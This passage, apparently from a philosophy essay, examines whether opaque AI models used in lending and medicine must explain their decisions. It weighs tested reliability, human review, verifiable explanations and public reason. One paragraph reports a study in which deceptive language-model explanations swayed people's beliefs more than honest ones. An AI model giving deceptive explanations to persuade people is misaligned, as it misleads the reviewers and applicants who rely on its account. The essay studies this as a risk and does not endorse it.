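The applicant whose record wrongly shows a late payment needs even less knowledge. Robbins holds that explanations should go to the person using the model, because only someone who knows about lending can judge whether a certain ratio of debt to income is a good reason for a refusal. But anyone who has never paid late can dispute the explanation "You paid late." The loan officer would probably accept that explanation, since late payments are an acceptable consideration. Robbins mentions in a footnote that explanations can help people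 contest incorrect decisions, but he treats this as a separate goal, so his third premise leaves it out. However, this does not show that the lender needs machine learning, because an ordinary program could report the late payment just as well.

### Judgement learned from cases

People may also be able to recognise acceptable considerations that they cannot turn into rules. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that we can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, or whether a driver decided for appropriate reasons, although we would struggle to write exact rules for either. Engineers turned to machine learning because such rules are hard to write. If Buijsman is right, a person could use an explanation to check a model and still be unable to program a substitute.

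This is convincing for perception and practical skills, but less so for loans and benefits, where people need to know the criteria in advance to plan around them. An official who claims to know a good reason when she sees one may also just be expressing a prejudice.

Some kinds of machine learning produce rules that people can read. Robbins says in a footnote that he is discussing deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and that other methods exist. So his conclusion about machine learning in general is broader than his argument. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes decision trees, which sort cases through a series of if-then questions, as generally transparent even though a computer learns them from data. The paper adds that a tree can express a simple idea clumsily. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose debt is greater than their savings.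 A tree that can compare each amount only with fixed thresholds would need a long series of rules to approximate this, and a person might learn no more from those rules than from the settings of a neural network.

The catch survives as a demand that organisations justify using an opaque model for decisions they have to explain. If an organisation can state its criteria and how much each one counts, it should usually apply them directly. A lender with short files of debts and payments would struggle to justify anything more complicated, while a hospital could easily justify using an opaque model to read scans. The catch also allows opaque models that only advise people who can explain the final decision themselves, as Buijsman later proposed (see "What an explanation should achieve").

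### Outputs that someone can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further and denies that post hoc explanations of individual outputs have any ethical value. His argument depends on whether anyone can verify the output.

People can verify some outputs independently. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. In a game, people can judge a move by the result. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked strange, and by one estimate had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The rest of the game showed how good the move was.

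Nobody can verify what Robbins calls *ideals*, such as a program's choice of the best candidate for a job. Even if the new employee does well, someone the employer rejected might have done better. He also classes the output of generative AI as non-verifiable because, although people can check the factual claims in a text, there is no single correct text to compare it with.

Robbins argues that an explanation has no ethical value in any of these cases. With a mole, the biopsy already gives the doctor control over the diagnosis. In chess or Go, a bad move harms nobody. Generated text only has to serve its purpose. Hiring is harder, because people need to evaluate the considerations behind the decision. But he compares a post hoc explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He does think explanations can help researchers,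 for instance by suggesting unknown signs of skin cancer to investigate.

Whether anyone verifies an output depends on what people do with it, as Robbins's favourite example shows. If a program calls a mole cancerous, a doctor will take a biopsy. If it wrongly calls the mole harmless, the doctor may not, and the patient may go home with cancer. Robbins noted in 2019 that a program of this kind performed poorly on dark skin. He was right that this was a failure of performance rather than of explanation, and comparing results by skin colour is a better way to find it than requiring explanations. But being able to verify an output in principle gives little protection to people whose results nobody checks. Lending has the same problem, since lenders find out whether the borrowers they accept repay, but not whether the applicants they refused would have.

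People can also check the facts behind an output that nobody can verify. The lender can't prove that the refused applicant would have been a bad borrower, but it can find out whether the late payment in the file is the applicant's. An explanation that mentions the late payment has ethical value because the applicant can learn from it what to check. The comparison with an outside committee doesn't account for this. Neither it nor Babic and Cohen's comparison with a judge's clerk accounts for the lender's ability to rerun the model.

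Robbins ends by advising organisations to avoid black-box models whenever they need interpretability. This is more moderate than his 2019 conclusion, which ruled out machine learning for every decision that requires an explanation. Under the newer advice, a law school could learn its weights from past students' records, or a lender could learn a scorecard from past loans, as long as people could read the result.

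## The argument that tested reliability is enough

Instead of explaining its model, a lender could point to the model's record. On this view, a decision-maker may rely on an opaque model if proper tests show that it performs well. Buijsman treats the main versions of this view as arguments from outcomes. They share roughly this reasoning:

1. Decision-makers should use whatever procedure gives the best outcomes, especially where mistakes do serious harm.
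2. Tests can show how well a model performs even if nobody knows how it works.
3. Opaque models sometimes perform better than any model people can follow.
4. So decision-makers may use a well-tested opaque model, and requiring an explanation would sometimes do harm.

The third premise is more plausible for scans than for short credit files (see "Whether explanations of opaque models are true"). The first is easier to doubt than it looks, because it concerns final outcomes, and people who use an accurate model do not necessarily decide better (see "Whether explanations help people judge a decision"). The second premise matters most here.

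### Three versions

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that there is no single "black box problem". Like Lipton, she thinks that "interpretability" has no precise meaning and that people usually want it as a means to something else. She advises taking each of those aims separately and looking for the best way to achieve it. According to Buijsman, she thinks a sufficiently reliable process is enough to justify believing its output. To address discrimination, she would look at how outcomes are distributed and use statistical techniques to correct any bias.

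Separating the worries helps in the loan case, where a copy of the credit file would be enough to reveal the false entry. But this approach works only for worries that somebody already has.

Alex John London, also a philosopher, argued in 2019 that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. His examples, like that of paracetamol, come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong. London would restrict each model to the task on which it has been tested, compare it with ordinary care in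 trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die from the extra mistakes a less accurate model makes. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account. That preference alone is a poor reason to accept more deaths. It matters more if it leads doctors to ignore a model they cannot follow, because patients then don't benefit from the model's extra accuracy.

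London's argument is convincing for diagnosis but harder to extend to lending, because a lender chooses what to count against an applicant, whereas nobody chose how lithium works. People can reasonably ask for the reasons behind a choice even when it predicts well.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call their version *computational reliabilism*. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, they argue, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right. They look for four signs of reliability:

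- *Verification and validation*: the program's results match known solutions and experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis*: the results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- *A history of implementations*: similar systems have succeeded or failed in use.
- *Expert knowledge*: people who know the field have judged the system and its results.

They also object that a second program built to explain the first may be just as opaque, in which case anyone who relies on it still depends on a program they can't understand. This objection does not apply to interpretable models.

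Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, adds that a system counts as reliable only if developers also maintain it properly. His best example shows why a high test score is not enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still counts it as unreliable because facial features are not a sign of criminality, a problem that experts in the field could have pointed out to the developers.

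The example makes the theory more plausible but also more demanding. An expert can reject the face classifier only because she knows it classifies people by their faces. If she knew only that it used "personal data" and scored 0.954, she might well approve it. So expert reviewers need to know something about what goes into a model, even if not how the model combines it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects that computational reliabilism doesn't say how accurate or robust a medical model must be. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that got lucky. Grote points out that if the old model was poor, a slightly better one would meet this definition.

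Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability is necessary for acting on a result but not sufficient. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the prediction doesn't determine which risk they should take.

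### When the people change

A test shows how a model performed on certain people under certain conditions. Grote argues that test results for models carry over to new settings less well than results for drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups, doctors often expect similar effects elsewhere. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city if that hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently.

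One model for detecting eye disease did better than expert ophthalmologists during training, but it could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. In a 2021 study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays, many were highly accurate in tests but relied on features such as text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. These are early examples, and Grote notes that larger training sets have since made image models more robust. But a model that does well in tests can still fail when it is used on people who differ from those in the test.

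Testing in each new hospital would show that such a model fails, but not necessarily why. Grote thinks highlighting the parts of an image a model uses can expose crude shortcuts like these, although this explains little about how the whole model works. He also accepts that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to work elsewhere.

London's answer is to use models only where someone has validated them and to keep checking them. That is good advice, but in lending, the checks are slow to reveal failures. If a lender tested its model on loans from prosperous years and a recession follows, the lender may not learn that the model has stopped working until many borrowers have defaulted.

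### When the test measures the wrong thing

A model can also pass every test because the tests use the wrong target. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the best-known example in 2019. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a program that predicted how much each patient would cost, as a substitute for how much care they needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Anyone who tested the program's predictions against actual costs would have found them accurate.

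The pneumonia model mentioned earlier raises a similar problem. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals treated them more aggressively. London denies that this shows a need for interpretability. The model correctly predicted who would die under standard practice, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been a mistake. London concludes that hospitals should test a model on the decision they intend to make with it.

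He is right about the mistake, but someone still had to notice it. According to the science magazine Nautilus, the researchers saw the strange result in a rule-based system they could read. They inferred that their neural network had learned the same thing from the same records, but it might have been hard to detect in the network. More tests on those records would have confirmed that patients with asthma survived more often. A trial of the model in use could have revealed the danger, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

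### Whether outcomes alone reveal discrimination

The healthcare program supports Krishnan's claim that people can find discrimination without an explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were, without needing to follow the model's calculations. But they needed medical records as well as the program's outputs. If they had compared the scores only with the costs the program was designed to predict, they would have missed the discrimination.

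Outcome data can also reveal a difference between groups without showing whether it is unfair, so people have to argue about which differences are acceptable. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so the second group's approval rate would be 75% of the first's. The lender could equalise the rates by approving 70 from each group, but it would then refuse 10 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 10 in the second who would default. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that many definitions of fairness conflict in this way, for human decision-makers as well as for algorithms.

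Statistics are even weaker evidence where the affected group is small or nobody has thought to look for it. They also cannot establish that a lender discriminated against a particular person. So outcomes are often enough to justify suspecting discrimination, and sometimes enough to prove it, but they cannot generally rule it out.

### Five hundred unidentified mistakes

Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions and is right 95% of the time. An investigator with perfect knowledge might find the following:

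| Decision | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 approvals | 7,700 | 300 | 3.75% |
| 2,000 refusals | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| All 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

The headline error rate of 5% is misleading for people who were refused, because the chance that their refusal was a mistake is 10%. For some of them, it could be much higher. If 100 of the refused applicants had someone else's late payment on file, 80 of those refusals might be wrong, compared with only 120 of the other 1,900. Nobody can tell from these figures which people the lender wrongly refused.

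The figures could still justify using the model. If loan officers would have made 1,000 mistakes in the same cases, the model halves that number, and going back to the officers would wrong more people. This is a strong argument for using the model, as long as its mistakes are no more serious than the officers' and do not fall mainly on one group.

Reliability also gives some support to each decision. Someone who knew only that the lender had refused an applicant would be right to bet that the refusal was correct, at odds of nine to one. Durán and Jongsma's argument about the chemotherapy dose relies on this kind of support. But it is only enough when nothing more specific is known about the case. Once the applicant says "That late payment isn't mine," the lender can't answer the objection by saying that the model is usually right, because it could say the same to all 200 people it wrongly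 refused. Grote similarly argues that a medical trial measures average effects, which do not settle the best treatment for one patient, and that a model's overall performance may not show that it is reliable in a particular case.

Buijsman considers a more ambitious defence based on John Rawls's idea of *imperfect procedural justice*. A criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. An individual verdict is then justified if the court followed the procedure consistently, even if the verdict is wrong. By the same reasoning, the refusal would be justified because the lender applied a reliable model in the usual way.

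The comparison with trials supports less than it seems to. A court that convicts an innocent person after a fair trial may have done nothing wrong, but the person still has a claim to have the conviction overturned when new evidence turns up. Trials are also fair partly because defendants have lawyers and can answer the evidence against them. A lender that copied only the success rate would leave out these protections. Reliability can excuse the lender for first refusing the loan, but it can't justify upholding the refusal after the applicant has shown that the entry is false.

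### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Loan officers also make mistakes, and they can't always say why. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They quote a researcher who says human credit checkers are more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. They also cite a review that found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. People often don't know what influenced them, and invent reasons afterwards. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues likewise trace the demand for transparent algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how humans decide.

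Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, worrying that AI should be more transparent is a mistake. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If loan officers hide their reasons or don't know them, perhaps lenders should ask more of loan officers.

Zerilli and colleagues themselves reach a more moderate conclusion. They support a right to explanation, but think it should cover only the kind of reasons people give each other, not an algorithm's inner workings. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They also want standards to depend on the stakes. Parole decisions call for continual checks on performance, whether a judge or a machine makes them,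 while a program that recommends web pages may only need to be certified in advance. They would accept a stricter standard for machines that could be far more accurate and less biased than people. But they say they know of nobody who has argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that investigators can examine the design of an algorithm far more easily than the wiring of a brain. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. A sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and the plane's stability system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would be true but wouldn't help prevent another crash. Engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor to prevent one.

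Their second argument is about models that nobody can sensibly describe as having reasons. A neural network that recognises dogs may combine the colours of several pixels in a formula that matches no human concept. They argue that because such a model has no ordinary reasons to report, people can only give an account of its design.

The crash is good evidence that investigators need access to a system's design, but weaker evidence that individuals do, because the refused applicant could not use a description of a neural network's layers.

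Günther and Kasirzadeh's better argument is that people can change an algorithm much more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for what the algorithm does. A lender that discovers its model penalises applicants for an irrelevant detail can correct this for everyone at once, which it could not do with the hunches of 200 loan officers. This justifies asking more of a lender that uses a model, but that should include testing and correcting the model as well as explaining it. A loan officer who refused the applicant because of the false late payment would also have to reconsider, however good the officer's record, so that example doesn't depend on a double standard.

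## Whether explanations help people judge a decision

A lender that trusts its model's test results will often still have a loan officer approve each refusal. Buijsman argues that this weakens the case for relying on tested accuracy, even for someone who cares only about results:

1. What matters is how often the final decisions are right.
2. When the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision, with the model as an adviser.
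3. People often reject good advice and follow bad advice.
4. So a more accurate model does not necessarily lead to better decisions.
5. Explanations would help people tell good advice from bad.
6. So anyone who cares about outcomes has a reason to want explanations.

The experiments support the fourth step much better than the fifth.

### Accurate advice and inaccurate decisions

Buijsman's first example is a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which people recruited online tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each of 16 reviews, they answered alone, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Those who saw the prediction without an explanation were right 55.5% of the time before seeing it and 53.9% afterwards. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer about 70% of the time. Buijsman points out that the model was 86% accurate,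 so people seem to have rejected good advice.

But the model was 86% accurate on reviews in general. The researchers had chosen the 16 reviews so that it was wrong about half of them, and ignoring advice that is right half the time doesn't make people less accurate. If people had kept and changed their answers at the same rates with a model that was right 86% of the time, they would have been right about 65% of the time, assuming its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. That is nine points better than they did alone, but 21 points worse than if they had followed the model. So the experiment suggests that people benefit from an accurate model's advice, but much less than they could.

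Buijsman's other main example is a field experiment with professionals. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out applicants with strong mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others had a tool whose accuracy they knew. The table gives Dell'Acqua's estimates for the 32 applications that counted.

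| Tool | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 19 |

Buijsman reports that recruiters did worse with the 85% accurate tool than with the 75% accurate one, but the gap in the table is only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua found a clearer difference only on a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, and even that was borderline. The evidence about attention is stronger, since recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application, although they did not click on significantly more applicant details.

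Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the instructions also described one tool as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well". It is therefore unclear whether the wording or the percentages affected the recruiters. People seem to respond weakly to percentages. Buijsman cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

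Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have done much better by following it every time. He concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. This is a problem for Buijsman, because if people do worse than the model would alone, an outcome-based argument might favour removing them rather than explaining the model to them. His best reply is that a person can sometimes find out things the model cannot. For example, a loan officer could ring the applicant and learn that the late payment belongs to someone else.

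Sometimes a model's accuracy does carry over to the people using it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and sided with the AI in 79% of disagreements. With its help, they corrected 384 mistakes but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Buijsman's third step is therefore true for only some tasks, so anyone who relies on it has to test the people and the model together.

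### Adding an explanation

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who get the same advice with and without one. They also have to look separately at the cases where the advice is wrong. If most of the advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their overall accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes.

The hotel experiment made this comparison, though Buijsman doesn't mention it. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that, according to LIME, had most influenced the verdict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice based on several kinds of data. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied laypeople interpreting radiology reports. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists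 diagnosed skin lesions with both kinds of support.

| Task | What the researchers measured | Advice only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Radiology reports | Right final answers after right advice, where people's first view was wrong | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Skin lesions | Accuracy, with melanomas and harmless lesions weighted equally | 79.9% | 82.7% |
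| Hotel reviews | Right first answers that people kept after wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Several kinds of data | Wrong advice that people overrode | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations helped people accept correct advice. In the two experiments with figures for wrong advice, explanations did not help people reject it, and the small drops could be due to chance. The dermatologists' gain could have come from following correct advice more often, catching more mistakes, or both. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

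*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* offers weak evidence that explanations can help. Clinicians in the study tried to recognise genetic syndromes from faces. Wrong predictions from the tool lowered their confidence by an average of 0.154 points when it showed which parts of the face it had used, and by 0.056 points when it did not. But the margins of error were large, and the researchers call for a bigger study.

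An earlier meta-analysis, from 2022, found that explanations listing the important factors or rules often do not improve decisions more than the prediction alone does (cited in Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026). A plain accuracy figure may be more useful. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment with fake hotel reviews and found that people who knew the model's accuracy were better at telling when to rely on it than people who saw a heatmap of important words.

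Buijsman accepts that common explanation methods do little or nothing to help people judge a decision. But since these methods did not help people predict the model's outputs either, he thinks the studies show only that current methods fail to explain, and are weak evidence about the effects of real understanding. His argument reasonably defends explanation as an ideal, but it does little to support a legal duty to explain, because decision-makers would meet that duty with the methods they have.

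### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that some explanations work and most do not because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the advice is correct.

Suppose a program says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, people must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the program draws its path, they can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This is much less work than solving the maze, although a bad path does not prove that there is no good one.

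Highlighted text sometimes gives a reader enough to check a program's answer, but not always. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a program says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, and the reader can stop there. In another, a program wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. That praise may be why the program classed the review as positive, but the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review to find that out, which is the work the program was meant to save them.

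Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. They counted a result as a success only if the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone, which is a high standard. The explanations failed in 21 cases. In three more, the teams succeeded, but they also succeeded without explanations, when people saw only the recommendation and the model's confidence. The other five were clear successes, and they were the only five in which the explanation allowed checking.

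The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. The five successes involved mazes and questions with a definite answer, and none involved a decision about a person. The failures included studies of lending, pretrial detention and fraud detection.

Later evidence fits the hypothesis. Buijsman describes a 2024 experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it when its accuracy fell. People can follow the steps of a puzzle, so they can check an explanation and notice where it goes wrong.

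A loan decision is much harder to check than the answer to a puzzle. Fok and Weld imagine two applicants with identical files, one of whom repays while the other defaults. A loan officer could not tell from any explanation of the model's forecast which applicant would repay. But the officer can still check the facts behind the forecast, such as whether a late payment in the file was really the applicant's.

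Fok and Weld also claim that, for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than whether the explanation faithfully describes the model. That is true of the maze, where a valid path is valid however the program found it, but not of the loan, where the officer uses the explanation to decide what to check. If the explanation cited only high debt, the officer would confirm the debt and uphold the refusal, even if the model had also relied on something else.

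### Explanations that persuade

Language models make it easy to produce explanations that people like, but a fluent explanation could make bad advice as convincing as good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking whether they are accurate or logical.

Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people. Each made 20 predictions about either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Some saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

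None of the explanations meaningfully changed accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who saw none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but were no more convincing than neutral ones. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which is old, but Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of newer models and did not expect a very different pattern.

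These explanations at least supported the prediction the model had made, but a decision-maker could mislead reviewers with deliberately false ones. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants more inclined to rely on an AI system used its explanations more, while those less inclined used the underlying evidence more. The link with explanations was weak, and the correlation doesn't establish whether explanations create trust or people who already trust the system are more likely to read them. Still, people may differ in which they use, so there is reason to give reviewers both the records and an explanation of them.

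Some explanation designs may make mistakes easier to see. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), earlier research found that causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question its decision when a written explanation and a visual one conflicted. But if both were wrong in the same direction, they were doubly misleading.

### What decision-subjects make of explanations

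Loan applicants might also catch a mistake, and they have more reason to look for one than loan officers do. But research on people affected by decisions has often measured how fair a decision feels to them instead of whether they can tell that it is wrong.

How fair people think a decision is depends heavily on its outcome. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which explanations generally improved non-experts' understanding, but their sense of fairness depended more on whether the outcome favoured them than on the style of explanation. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports a loan experiment in which participants explained why the model had seemed fair or unfair. Some compared their results with other people's or with their own earlier ones,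 and some mentioned transparency. One objected that the model favoured customers who "generally don't need loans in the first place", while another thought credit scores were accurate and therefore fair to use.

Those last two comments are sensible arguments about the lender's rule, but they don't show whether either person would have noticed a false entry in their own file. Feeling fairly treated can even work against an applicant, because someone who finds a letter reasonable has less reason to ask for the records behind it.

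Fok and Weld apply their hypothesis only to decision-makers, but it gives some reason to expect applicants to be better than loan officers at catching factual mistakes, since applicants can often check an entry from memory. Researchers could test this by planting a false entry in participants' files and comparing a letter that names the entry with one that does not. The result would be far more relevant to accountability than another survey of how fair the letters seemed.

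### Human review as a safeguard

Rules that require a human to review a model's output assume that the reviewer will notice when it is wrong, but even experts may not. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, by Ankolekar, describes a study in which wrong AI suggestions drew radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong diagnosis, whatever their level of experience. Ankolekar adds that a doctor who has already deferred to the AI may give the patient its conclusion instead of an independent assessment.

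Being willing to disagree with an AI is not enough either. In the study of ear diseases, professors rejected the AI's advice in 34% of disagreements, compared with 16% for senior residents. But the professors reached the right diagnosis in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

The number of decisions that reviewers overturn is therefore a poor measure of how well they judge those decisions. In the earlier example, a lender refuses 2,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. If its loan officers reversed 40% of the wrong refusals, about the rate at which people overrode wrong advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, and 5% of the right ones, they would overturn 80 wrong refusals and 90 right ones.

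| Refusals | Number | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Right | 1,800 | 90 | 1,710 |

The lender could truthfully report that its officers had reviewed every refusal and reversed 170 of them. More than half of those reversals would be mistakes, and 120 people would still have been wrongly refused. A regulator would need to know how often officers reverse correct refusals and how often they miss wrong ones. The lender could estimate both rates by mixing files with known errors into the officers' ordinary work.

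The evidence supports requiring decision-makers to run such tests before they count human review as a safeguard. It also supports giving reviewers the original records, the authority to overturn a decision and enough time to investigate. Fok and Weld discuss systems that set out evidence for and against several options without recommending one. These systems force people to think but take more time and effort to use. Buijsman would go further and change what the model is for (see "What an explanation should achieve").

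Without such conditions, human review can leave people worse off. Ankolekar points out that a clinician's involvement may weaken a patient's legal claim to an explanation, because some European protections cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing" (see "What the law requires and what has decided disputes"). A reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends could therefore deprive the patient of a right without catching any mistakes.

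## Justification by reasons everyone can accept

A reviewer who has the full file and can reverse a refusal still needs a standard for judging whether the refusal was justified, and the lender and the applicant may not share one. The lender may think it fair to use anything that predicts repayment, while the applicant may think people should be judged only on their own conduct. One response to such disagreements is *public reason*, the requirement that those who make rules for everyone justify them with reasons that reasonable people of differing views can accept.

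### Public reason from Rawls onwards

The idea has roots in Rousseau and Kant, but its best-known modern version is in John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls thought that people in a free society would always disagree about religion, morality and how to live, however carefully they reasoned, yet the state enforces the same laws on all of them. If officials can defend a law only by appealing to one group's doctrine, everyone else is subject to that group's will. Rawls therefore wanted officials to defend the most basic laws by appealing to widely accepted facts and to values people can share whatever else they believe, such as equal liberty and equality of opportunity.

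"Reasonable" here describes people who are willing to cooperate on fair terms and who accept that others can disagree with them in good faith, so a racist cannot veto equal treatment. Even a true belief can be the wrong kind of reason for coercing people. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example that even if the Pope knew God's will, Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing atheists.

Later philosophers have developed the idea differently. On Jonathan Quong's definition, a society must be able to justify its laws and institutions to every member from "some common point of view". Gerald Gaus would let people accept the same rule for different reasons. He also applies the test to decision-making power in general, so it can cover lending by banks, which do not make laws.

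### Whose standards should prevail

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applied the idea to algorithmic decisions. In his example, a bank rejects a customer's loan application and the customer asks it to justify the decision. The bank might cite the past success of its machine-learning methods, the scientific rigour of a psychometric test or, more fancifully, divine providence. The answer will not satisfy a customer who doubts the machine learning, science or religious belief it relies on.

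Binns argues that every algorithmic system rests on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. For example, a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans may assume that a correlation in past loans is a good enough basis for a decision, which is a claim about knowledge, and that it is fair to treat one person according to how other people behaved, which is a claim about values. If the bank can settle these disputes by its own standards, accountability becomes a formality. If customers can settle them by theirs, anyone the bank refuses can veto even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns concludes that the bank must be able to defend its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept.

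This also limits what people can complain about. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a letting agency removes that bias from its scoring system. Tenants who lose their advantage can't object, because their religion was never an acceptable reason for favouring them.

Binns argues that a further test is still useful even though democratic laws already restrict algorithmic decisions, because legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop and a company may notice it is breaking a law only when it has to spell out its goals and their limits.

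### What a lender would have to defend

In the credit example, Binns would have the bank explain where its data came from and defend its modelling assumptions, error rates, thresholds and any measures against discrimination. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) turns a similar list into a general requirement. Under *design publicity*, an organisation publishes a system's goals, how it translated them into something a computer can measure, how well the system achieves them, and proof that it applies the same rule to everyone.

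A technical explanation covers much less, as the loan case shows.

| Design choice | What a technical explanation might report | What the lender would have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts default | Why default is the right thing to predict |
| Data | The model learned from past loans | Why those records are accurate and free of past discrimination |
| Inputs | The late payment lowered the score | Why late payments should count, and by how much |
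| Errors | A score of 0.35 is below 0.50 | Why the threshold is 0.50, and how many good borrowers it excludes |

The threshold contains a value judgement, although it looks like a technical setting. Suppose the score is the probability *p* that an applicant will repay, and the lender earns *g* on a repaid loan and loses *L* on a default. Lending is profitable on average when *p* is greater than L/(L + g). A threshold of 0.50 makes sense only if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. If a default costs four times as much, the threshold should be 4/5, or 0.80, and the lender should refuse even the typical applicant, who scores 0.70.

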